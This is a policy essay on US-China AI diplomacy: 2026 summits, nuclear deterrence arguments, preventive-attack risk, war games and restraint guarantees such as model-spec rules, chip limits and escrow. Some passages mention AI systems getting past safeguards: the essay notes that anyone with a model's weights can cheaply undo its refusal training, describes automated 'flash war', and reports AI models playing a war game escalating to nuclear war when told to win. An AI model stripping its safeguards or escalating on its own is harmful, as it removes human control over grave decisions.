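Direct talks between the US and China were slow to reach the difficult subjects. After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The summit also created a trade body for "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* said this left advanced chips, AI and military technology "outside the room".

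At the Washington summit of September 2026, the United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, to exchange views on its risks and benefits. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry added that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House did not say when the incident channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose.

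The summit led to no sharing of advanced technology. Trump told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead, and perhaps a year and a half. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He also refused to slow American development. A few weeks earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

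In Stafford and Trager's terms, Trump was talking as if the United States were a leader too far ahead to need a deal. Bessent's remark suggests that the administration thinks defeat would be very damaging. In the model, that belief makes a leader more willing to share, but only if it thinks the laggard might win. Asia Society's estimate of a two- to three-month gap would make a win by the laggard much more plausible than Trump's estimate does. The two governments might therefore fail to reach a deal simply because they disagree about the size of the gap.

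The plans became a little more specific in November. Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a real but limited transfer of knowledge. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent's remarks left it unclear whether the incident channel was working yet.

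When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's view that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". If both armed forces keep to it, the agreement could make an accidental war less likely, but neither side has explained how it would check that the other is complying. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, and said he wanted to sell China only older chips. The Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting.

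## The argument that nuclear weapons deter war either way

An American lead in AI can deter China, or frighten it into attacking, only if Chinese leaders think AI would change how a war turned out. James Fearon, whose 1995 article shaped the bargaining theory of war, argues in a chapter of the Perry World House volume (RAND, September 2025) that even superintelligence is unlikely to let one nuclear power conquer another or force it to give up something vital. If he is right, the United States could share military AI with China or withhold it without greatly changing the risk of war between them.

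### Why North Korea is safe

Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, thinks nuclear weapons transformed international politics mainly because they removed this requirement. A country losing on the battlefield can still destroy the winner's cities, so a better army no longer makes an invasion safe.

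Fearon's main example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny. In the past, such a weak state would have needed a powerful ally to survive against a determined great power. Now North Korea can deter an invasion by itself, and the far larger American arsenal has not enabled the United States to stop North Korea's nuclear programme. By the same reasoning, an AI boom that multiplied the American economy would not make invading China safer.

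North Korea is an imperfect example because other things may also have deterred an invasion. It can bombard Seoul with conventional missiles, China might defend it, and nobody invaded it in the half-century between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006. But Fearon only needs to show that nuclear weapons would be enough on their own, and it is hard to think of anything an American president could gain by invading that would be worth losing Los Angeles.

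In terms of the bargaining models, nuclear weapons make war far more destructive and limit how much AI can shift the balance of power. In Powell's model, no shift in power is large enough to cause a war that would destroy half of what the states are disputing. An all-out nuclear war would destroy much more.

Nuclear powers can still fight limited wars or threaten larger ones. Fearon compares great-power conflicts before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. Kim Jong Un would probably risk more to stay in power than any foreign government would to remove him. Taiwan is harder to judge because China and the United States both care a great deal about it.

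### Could AI find and destroy every weapon?

To undo these effects, AI would have to enable either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. To disarm China, the United States would have to find its missile submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons, and destroy them all before China could use any. AI might be excellent at spotting a launcher in satellite images, but thousands of sensors, missiles and people would also have to perform as planned.

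Suppose China has 100 launchers and the United States has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the failures are independent, the United States has a 37% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 95%, it would need a 99.95% chance of destroying each launcher. The failures might not be independent. A breakthrough in undersea sensing could expose every submarine at once, but a single wrong assumption in the attack could also leave every launcher intact.

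The United States could test the missiles but not the whole attack. Simulations would depend on guesses about Chinese forces, and Fearon does not see how AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. If an AI system gave a president an estimate of 95%, nobody could check the figure without attacking.

China could also use decoys and other deceptions to make its weapons harder to find. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues that no computer, however advanced, could combine the sensor data well enough for a disarming strike. Fearon credits Andrew Lim with the idea that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the nuclear powers could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. But moving submarines to a lake would take years, so this defence would work much better against gradual progress in AI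 than against a sudden leap.

A cyberattack on China's nuclear command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the United States would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. China could protect these systems by isolating them further from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes.

A missile defence would have to cope with decoys and with weapons that change course unpredictably. Even a perfect one would not stop bombs delivered by other means. A state could smuggle bombs into an enemy's cities in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs, or release undersea drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences could not stop. It is apparently doing so in part because of concerns about American missile defence.

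Fearon admits that these arguments would fail against an AI that could control the minds of military officers. But he says that if people may imagine an AI with any ability, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere immediately. Rendall and colleagues cite the opposite view, that people speculating about whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a good reason to doubt anyone's confidence about superintelligence, including Fearon's, but it doesn't show how the weapons would be found and destroyed.

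In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Delaney estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. A reader who had studied the question replied that the chance was below 10%, because almost none of the military abilities people imagine would reliably overcome a second-strike capability. One possible route Delaney gives is runaway economic growth, but North Korea's survival suggests that growth alone would not be enough against a nuclear power. The other routes would have to overcome the practical obstacles that Fearon describes. Delaney's estimate therefore looks too high, at least for the first few years after superintelligence arrives.

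### What sharing and withholding could still change

Nuclear weapons protect a country's own territory much better than they protect a disputed island. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that its nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital. Drones have already helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, though its opponent had no nuclear weapons. If China developed much better AI targeting first, it could disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Nuclear deterrence therefore does not refute Noah Smith's argument for keeping a lead, because Smith was worried about Taiwan, not the conquest of America.

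But Fearon also expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in most conventional battles, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. The United States could protect its conventional missiles by putting them on submarines, mobile launchers and bombers. These measures would reduce the danger of sharing if they were in place before China could use the technology.

Equal access to AI might even discourage an attack. If both countries could hack each other's military networks, neither would be sure that its own systems would work, so a complicated operation such as an invasion would be riskier to start. If only one country could, it might become more willing to attack. This gives some support to sharing, although a government would be reluctant to give its rival better hacking tools.

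Withholding military AI could make nuclear forces more dangerous even if it did not make war rational. A China that feared for its deterrent would probably build more warheads and hide them in more places. It might also let computers decide when to launch. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and suggest that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, but a frightened government could secretly break that agreement.

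Fearon is more worried about terrorists than about great powers. AI could help individuals or small groups make biological and chemical weapons, and the threat of nuclear retaliation would do little to deter them. This is a stronger objection to publishing a model for anyone to download than to sharing it with the Chinese government, which has its own reasons to fear terrorism.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

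In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out the variables that push states towards preventive war and apply them to AGI in three scenarios. They find that war is unlikely overall, but that a state is more likely to start one to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks, which could fall short of war.

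A preventive attack makes sense only if leaders expect a rival's AI to shift the balance of power greatly. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. The researchers also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

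Leaders must also know when to attack and be able to do enough damage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably not be good enough to justify a war.

Finally, attacking must look better than the alternatives. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, suggests that China might be content for the United States to develop AGI first. China could steal American research, copy what worked and hope to put the technology to use faster than the United States did. An attack would then be counterproductive, because it would slow the research China was copying. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI developed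 by a private company.

A state that already has AGI, by contrast, knows what its own systems can do, and it may expect them to help it win a war or limit the retaliation. In Bas and Coe's model, too, a state may fight to keep a monopoly that it would otherwise lose. The finding about monopolies suggests that if the United States gets AGI first, it is more likely than China to attack, to stop China from catching up. Export controls would remove this temptation only if they kept China from getting close, not if they merely delayed it.

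Nuclear weapons are also much better at deterring open war than minor sabotage. Mueller notes that some attacks on AI would cost very little, so a state might try one even if it probably wouldn't work. A state whose training run was hacked might not know who did it, and nobody would believe its threat to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Sabotage could therefore be frequent even if the low estimates for preventive war are correct.

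### What leaders believe

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how fast it is actually approaching or what it will do. Even if a disarming strike is technically impossible, a government could attack because it thinks its rival will soon be able to carry one out. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast with Mueller, his colleague David Frelinger says "self-induced fears" about AGI make the system less stable.

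A false belief that AI can reduce the damage from retaliation would be most dangerous in a crisis. Suppose a leader rates the damage from nuclear war at 100 if the enemy strikes first, 95 if the leader does, because most of the enemy's weapons would survive and hit back, and 0 if neither does. Striking first then reduces the expected damage only if the leader is more than 95% sure that the enemy is about to strike. If the leader believes AI would reduce the damage from retaliation to 60, the leader will act on a threshold of 60%, even if that belief is wrong. An enemy who suspects this will also have more reason to strike first.

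Fearon agrees that such mutual fears are more dangerous than a planned attack in peacetime. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack. Fearon's technical arguments may therefore help keep the peace only if governments accept them.

The newsletter Import AI points out that if, as RAND's research on preventive attack suggests, the risk is highest when leaders believe in very powerful AI, warning them about it could make an attack more likely. But leaders who hear nothing may become convinced suddenly and late, as Dean Ball fears will happen in China.

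### Cuba and the problem of promises

Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence against the argument that nuclear weapons would deter war either way. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. The researchers think a state might take a similar risk to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

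The Cuban missile crisis shows that nuclear weapons do not stop leaders from taking enormous risks, but it is weaker evidence that leaders would start a war over AI. The Soviet missiles were physical weapons that American aircraft had photographed, while an AI threat might be a forecast of what a data centre would produce next year. President Kennedy also chose a blockade and a deal over an invasion. Fearon's comparison with an auction fits this case well, since both sides raised the risk until they reached that deal.

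Delaney objects that nothing would hold a country to its promises once it had a decisive strategic advantage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* concludes that this commitment problem could give a rival a rational case for attacking first.

This objection is weaker if Fearon is right about nuclear forces. China could then respond with nuclear weapons to an invasion or an attempt to overthrow its government, whatever the United States had promised. But it could hardly threaten nuclear war over a broken trade agreement or a refusal to share medicines. China would be safe from conquest but not from American pressure on less vital matters, and it would probably not start a war over such matters.

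Commitments made before AGI have a similar weakness. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that first decide how closely to supervise their own AI industries. In each period until AGI arrives, they then choose to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. Inspections help at first, but as AGI seems to get closer, less time remains to punish cheating, and only penalties that would still work after AGI arrives can deter it. Nuclear retaliation would still work, but it is far too extreme a response to secret research.

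RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* is more pessimistic. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which two states' economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but each state has an incentive to sabotage the other. Adding "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the contest less stable. This result depends on such weapons being possible, which Fearon disputes.

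### Is a slow race or a fast one more dangerous?

If beliefs matter so much, so does the speed of AI development, because it determines how long governments have to guess about each other's progress. Sarah Kreps, also writing in the Perry World House volume, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which everyone expects AGI but nobody knows how close it is. A quicker race would shorten this period, which she compares with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

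Kreps also hopes that AGI itself would help, because a government could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect the world economy. If rival governments used similar simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move. But a government might trust a simulation that was wrong, and it would probably keep its best forecasts to itself.

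Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed is the danger. AI companies that compete fiercely already cut corners on safety. Outside testers used to have months to test some models before release, but by 2025 they often had days or weeks. Brundage expects armed forces to face the same pressure. One possible result is a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene, as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. Nuclear deterrence would not reliably prevent this, because it works by making leaders afraid to choose war, and here no leader would have chosen it. Mueller worries less about such cases and cites strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, though that history includes no wars between largely automated forces.

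Brundage also points out that the Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and new thinking about deterrence. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis showed that they needed one. AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months, leaving little time to learn from a first crisis.

If each year of uncertainty carries a 2% risk of war, the total risk is about 33% over 20 years and about 10% over five. A faster race that shortens the uncertainty from 20 years to five is therefore safer unless it raises the yearly risk above about 7.8%, nearly four times as high. Kreps would expect a smaller increase than that, and Brundage would expect a larger one.

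Kreps and Brundage also disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues were reporting that estimates of the time remaining had fallen quickly and that many people expected AGI within a decade. A long, slow approach to AGI now looks less likely than Kreps assumed, so Brundage's worry is more pressing.

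Kreps's argument for speed also depends on openness. She assumes that governments can see test results, computing use and other signs of a rival's progress, and she welcomes American support for models that anyone can download. A fast, secret race would combine the dangers that she and Brundage describe. The United States could reduce the danger by sharing information about what its models can do, even if it withheld the chips and the models themselves. However, revealing a large lead might alarm China more than uncertainty would.

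### What war games can show

No government has had to decide whether to attack a rival close to AGI, so researchers have used war games to explore what one might do. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game similar to the one that Katzke and Futerman cite. It typically has four teams, some representing governments such as those of the United States and China. In the game, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used force to keep the leader from deploying transformative AI, and the game's developers said this concern had grown over time.

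RAND has designed a game called Breakwater to study preventive attacks directly. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) says the game explores when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about the timing of AGI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND offers only "initial observations and hypotheses" from the early plays. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes an earlier game that dealt more broadly with how national leaders make decisions as AGI enters their economies and armed forces.

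These games can reveal problems that planners have overlooked. In a RAND exercise that Predd and colleagues describe, participants learned that a leading American company had crossed a threshold that it said amounted to AGI and wanted government support. They realised they would have to judge whether such claims, and the reported timetable of a Chinese crash programme, were accurate. A real president would face the same difficulty, and a wrong judgement could lead to panic or complacency.

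A game cannot show how likely a war is. If four out of ten plays ended in war, the true rate for that game could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, and the real-world rate could differ from the game's. The designers also decide what the players are trying to achieve.

War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* shows how much players' goals can matter in a war game. In the game it reports, AI models played two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The two sides avoided war, even when one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the designers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear war. The designers ran the game only a few times and did not use human players, so the results are weak evidence of how Chinese or American leaders would behave. They do suggest that a game whose players must win the AI race could produce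 more attacks than one whose players must also ensure their countries survive.

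## The argument for keeping the lead and giving guarantees

A country that leads in military AI can also keep its technology to itself and try to make its rivals fear it less. The United States could keep denying China the best American chips and models while convincing Chinese leaders that it would never use its own AI to destroy their state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls this strategy restraint.

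The United States would promise only to refrain from "trampling," Patell and Guest's word for an attack on another country's survival by a state with a decisive strategic advantage. It could still compete with China for trade and allies. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will give any state such an advantage, but China might attack because it expected the United States to gain one. They argue that restraint would serve American interests, since a preventive war would badly hurt the United States even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

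### Why an aggressive government would promise too

Words alone would not reassure China, because an American government that planned to dominate it would say the same things. Actions are better evidence, but Patell and Guest see two problems with them. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that American behaviour today, while China can still do serious harm, may not show how the United States would behave once China no longer could. The second is that penalties that look heavy now may look light later. If AI made the American economy ten times as large, a $1 trillion penalty would hurt about as much as a $100 billion penalty would today.

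The type shift problem is that a government's aims can change. Even if China completely trusted the current US president, it might fear the next one, or fear that overwhelming power would change the current one's aims.

States often make their intentions believable by paying a price, which theorists call costly signalling. There are four kinds of cost:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
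|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that it would lose its reputation by breaking |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops in a crisis |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Running a military base abroad |
| Reducible costs | Now, with some of the money back if it keeps its promise | A deposit with a third country |

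Sunk costs can show that a state is willing to fight, but they are bad at showing restraint. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 50, and an aggressive American government would value dominating China at 100. A restrained government would pay up to 50 for a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 150, because the signal would also give it time to achieve dominance. China learns nothing from the payment because an aggressive government would match any amount a restrained one would pay. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

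Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they change what the United States would gain by dominating China. In Patell and Guest's model, they can prevent a war if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from domination, which is 100 in this example. Both kinds of government then make the promise. China doesn't learn which kind it is dealing with, but it doesn't need to, because neither would gain by breaking the promise.

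It is hard to make the penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, and a dominant United States might not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think the United States would still lose something by becoming a tyrant that nobody admired, but probably not enough to make it keep its promise.

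They call the strongest option a foreclosure guarantee, which makes trampling difficult or impossible whatever the government wants. The United States might build AI systems that lacked the necessary abilities, or that had them but refused to use them to threaten another country's survival.

### Rules in models, limits in chips and deposits abroad

A model specification is a document that describes how a developer wants an AI system to behave, and the developer trains the system to follow it. American developers could add a rule against helping to violate another country's sovereignty. If the training worked, the system would refuse an officer's request to plan the overthrow of the Chinese government. The principle would not be new, since the United States has already promised to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China.

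China could read the published rule and test any model it had access to, but it would have much more trouble checking the models that American forces used. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests, so a model that passed China's tests this month might fail them next month. They think the rule would have some value as a signal even if the United States could evade it, particularly if changing it required a public procedure.

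The limits could instead be built into the chips. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are proposed mechanisms that would make AI chips enforce agreed restrictions, such as a ban on developing systems able to carry out devastating cyberattacks. The technology may need several more years of work. China would have to verify that the mechanisms worked and that nobody had tampered with them. It would also have to rule out a secret data centre full of chips without them, which could mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

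Neither measure would necessarily stop AI from contributing to a dangerous invention. A system that refused to plan an attack on submarines could still help oceanographers build better undersea sensors, which the navy could then use to hunt submarines. The system might also help build a successor without the rule. Engineers could try to make each system refuse to build a successor that lacked the rule, but the rule would then be hard to correct if it turned out to be a mistake. AI developers want to be able to change a system's goals to prevent accidents.

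An escrow is a deposit that a third party holds as security for a promise. The United States could back a promise not to trample China by putting many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and using them remotely for ordinary work. If it broke the promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. A deposit of money would have to be returned eventually, and an aggressive government could wait to get it back before attacking. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely because the United States could keep using them.

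China could check this guarantee more easily than a rule inside a model, since its inspectors could visit the site and count the chips. But they would also need to know how many chips the United States had kept at home. The deposit might be too small to matter to a country that AI had made very rich. Patell and Guest suggest depositing prized historical artefacts, which AI would not make more plentiful. A United States with a decisive advantage might also take its property back by force, although it would have to attack the host and China at the same time to stop the host from destroying the property first.

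The United States would be taking a risk too. The host might seize the chips under Chinese pressure, or a third state might bomb them, as Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to such an arrangement today, and they aren't sure it should.

### How much reassurance would be enough

If the Chinese government were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it to trample China, these guarantees would probably fail. Patell and Guest think that making them work in that case might require technical breakthroughs as well as a great deal of new policy. But a real Chinese government would probably have doubts about whether such an advantage was possible, whether the United States would get it, or whether an American president would use it that way. It might also expect to catch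 up eventually, in which case the guarantees would only have to last until then.

In the model, China does not start a preventive war if it thinks the probability that the United States will trample it is c/V or less, where c is China's loss from a preventive war and V is its loss from being trampled.

Suppose a preventive war would be a fifth as bad for China as being trampled, so the threshold for starting one is a 20% risk of being trampled. Suppose China also thinks a United States with a decisive advantage would be 80% likely to trample it. If China is certain that the advantage is coming, guarantees have to reduce that 80% to 20%. Now suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 70% chance that the United States will get it. The overall risk is then 28%, and guarantees only have to reduce the 80% to about 57%. A published rule and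 some new laws might conceivably do that, though nobody can measure how much they would change China's estimate.

The model also assumes that an attack would certainly stop the American project. If an attack had only a 50% chance of working, and failure left China in the same danger as before, the threshold would double to 40%. China would then hold off in the second case without any guarantees. If China expected any attack to lead to a nuclear war worse than being trampled, it would never attack. Guarantees therefore matter most for attacks that China expects to stay limited, such as sabotage.

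The United States would not know where the threshold was, and it might learn that its guarantees had failed only when China attacked. Regular talks could help by showing how frightened China was and which guarantees it took seriously, even though China would have little reason to take a diplomat's assurances at face value.

### Rewards and resilience

Promises are one of several ways to make an attack less attractive. In the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller discusses "reassure and reward", a strategy of making peace look better to a potential attacker. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that began a disastrous war because it thought its position was desperate, and can imagine Chinese leaders feeling much the same if they were decisively losing the race to AGI.

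The rewards might include exchanges of technology between American and Chinese companies, so this strategy can overlap with sharing. The United States could also be more open about its plans, or deliberately leave its data centres vulnerable so that China could punish it for breaking its word. Mueller thinks rewards usually work best if they continue only while the other side behaves well, as in the tech-sharing bargain.

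Mueller is cautious about how much this could achieve with China in the near term. Reputations change slowly, and foreign governments can nearly always find some action or remark that confirms their suspicions. Racing hard towards AGI would make reassurance harder, but slowing down might not change many minds. Mueller also wants the leader to avoid overselling the military power that AGI would bring. The American government has limited influence over this, because AI companies talk about AGI more than it does and have an incentive to make it sound momentous to investors. Amodei, for example, has compared a country without powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines, which is unlikely to reassure other governments.

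In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr offers an alternative to MAIM, the system of mutual sabotage. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Even if the United States had promised not to trample China, China might still fear that a United States with AGI would strike Chinese data centres to keep its monopoly. A formal promise not to attack AI projects could ease that fear.

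Mazarr thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. In Mazarr's proposal, the United States would also invest enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, improve its intelligence on Chinese progress, and prepare its AI industry and wider society to withstand attacks and accidents. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace in the Cold War depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM would have both sides constantly threatening to attack first.

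This proposal assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and in some fields well before others, so that no single advance lets one state dominate. Governments would then have time to build defences and gain some confidence in each other. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, they might not have time for either.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put more weight on resilience than on promises. Their strategy aims to get the United States through the transition to AGI without a disaster and with as many choices as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down. In a RAND podcast, they compare the race to shooting unmapped rapids, where much of the task is to survive.

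The term "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy, where it meant being able to absorb an attack without having to respond immediately. In the 1950s the superpowers had good reason to fear a surprise attack. By the late 1960s both had forces that were much more likely to survive one, so leaders had more time to think in a crisis. A resilient AI industry might similarly let an American president treat the loss of a data centre as a setback instead of a reason for war.

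Resilience should make sabotage less tempting, but China would learn nothing from it about what the United States would do with AGI, and it could leave Chinese leaders feeling more helpless. The nuclear standoff became safer because both sides' forces became harder to destroy. For the AI rivalry to become safer in the same way, the United States would have to accept Chinese data centres that it could not easily attack.

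Mueller recognises that the United States can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed enough to reassure China. Still, backup sites and better ways to identify a hacker add little to a country's power to attack, so they should not alarm China much. The Rideout strategy's defences against AI-enabled weapons are harder to judge, because a defence that could also stop Chinese nuclear missiles would threaten the deterrent China relies on to prevent trampling.

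### Can a president bind the next one?

Suppose each presidential term has a 10% chance of bringing in a government that would trample China if it could. The chance of at least one such government is 19% over two terms, 27% over three and 41% over five. If China were sure of a lasting American advantage and its threshold were 20%, a guarantee that depended on the president's character would be good enough for two terms but not three.

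Patell and Guest suggest appointing military and political leaders with a record of restraint, but a later president could replace them. They also suggest a law to give Congress more control over any first strike, because a law would be harder to reverse. But recent administrations have argued that they did not need congressional approval for air strikes in Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. Members of Congress proposed bills to change the rules in 2014, 2021 and 2023, but none passed.

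The wording of such a law would matter. The 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An automated first strike might fall outside that definition, since it could take an hour and involve no soldiers. A president might also choose covert action. Current law normally requires advance notice to the congressional intelligence committees, but in extraordinary circumstances the president can limit it to eight members of Congress or delay it.

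Congress could close these gaps, but a later Congress could reopen them. Repealing a law takes time and happens in public, so China would at least get a warning. The warning would help if China could still respond, but it would be nearly useless if it came after the United States had gained a decisive advantage.

An automatic penalty might avoid the need to trust later governments. For example, sensors that detected an American first strike could trigger a switch that cut the power to American military data centres. As a partial precedent, Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under that agreement, if a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But the sanctions penalised Iran, and no similar penalty stopped the United States from leaving under a new president in 2018. The power switch would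 also be dangerous if China could trigger it by faking evidence of an attack.

### What would remain of the lead?

China would be more likely to believe a guarantee it could verify through inspections, but those inspections could give away the technology. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast AI with nuclear power. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's other military forces, but inspectors who examined an advanced AI model closely enough to verify its limits might learn about its algorithms, training data and how the armed forces used it. If China learned enough to copy the model, the United States would have shared the technology it meant to keep. The problem is less severe for a deposit of chips, because inspectors could count them without seeing any models.

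China might also hold the American government responsible for what private companies could do. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers saw the achievements of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program mastered the game of Go, as an extension of American state power. A promise that covered the Pentagon's systems but not those of OpenAI or Google would leave much of China's fear in place.

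A guarantee could also be so strong that it removed the advantage. To prevent every invention that might help it overpower China, the United States would have to keep AI out of much useful research. Patell and Guest themselves ask whether a state whose chips blocked all the dangerous abilities would be choosing not to use a decisive advantage or wouldn't have one.

Taiwan makes it harder to choose a guarantee of the right strength. One of Patell and Guest's ideas is a missile that disables itself if it enters an adversary's airspace. If most American missiles did this, China would have less reason to fear a first strike, but the United States could not use those missiles against bases in mainland China during a war over Taiwan. The lead would then do less to deter an invasion, and Noah Smith wanted the lead in order to deter one.

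A rule about sovereignty would cause a similar dispute. China regards Taiwan as its territory, so it could say that an AI system helping to defend the island was breaking the rule. The United States could interpret the rule loosely. It justified its 2025 strikes on Iran partly as the defence of another country, and Patell and Guest note that a government could use the same argument to excuse trampling.

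Some American strategists would object to giving up any options so early. Chessen (2026), in *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, warns that a government can lose options by committing itself to a strategy too soon or too late. Guarantees work by removing options, so they conflict with this advice. But waiting is risky, because a modest guarantee may be enough while China doubts that an American advantage is close, but much too weak once China is convinced. Even an early guarantee could alarm China if it seemed to reveal a secret. For instance, China might take new rules for classified weapons designed by AI as a sign that such weapons were nearly ready.

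The safest guarantees to start with are those that require few concessions and reveal little. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) suggests using the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons as a foundation for talks about restraint in AGI. That agreement left the American lead intact but put no limits on what the United States could do with AGI.

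## Whether civilian or safety technology can be shared without arming a rival

Several proposals for avoiding war assume that the United States can separate AI that is safe to share with China from AI that is not. Amodei would rent models to China for cancer research but block requests to design hydrogen bombs. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares discoveries that raise the laggard's income but not its military strength. If the United States can make this separation, sharing gives China a reason to keep the peace without improving its chances in a war. If it can't, Dodge and Hochberg have a much stronger case, because any agreement to share AI would also arm China.

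The division doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose again that Xi would attack Taiwan only if he put the chance of victory above two-thirds, and that he now puts it at 60%. Medical models with some unforeseen military use might raise his estimate to 62%, which would not lead him to attack, but logistics models that raised it to 70% would. Karl Mueller observes in the Perry World House volume that sharing technology may make a rival less hostile but also tends to make it better able to attack.

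### Civilian help in exchange for restraint

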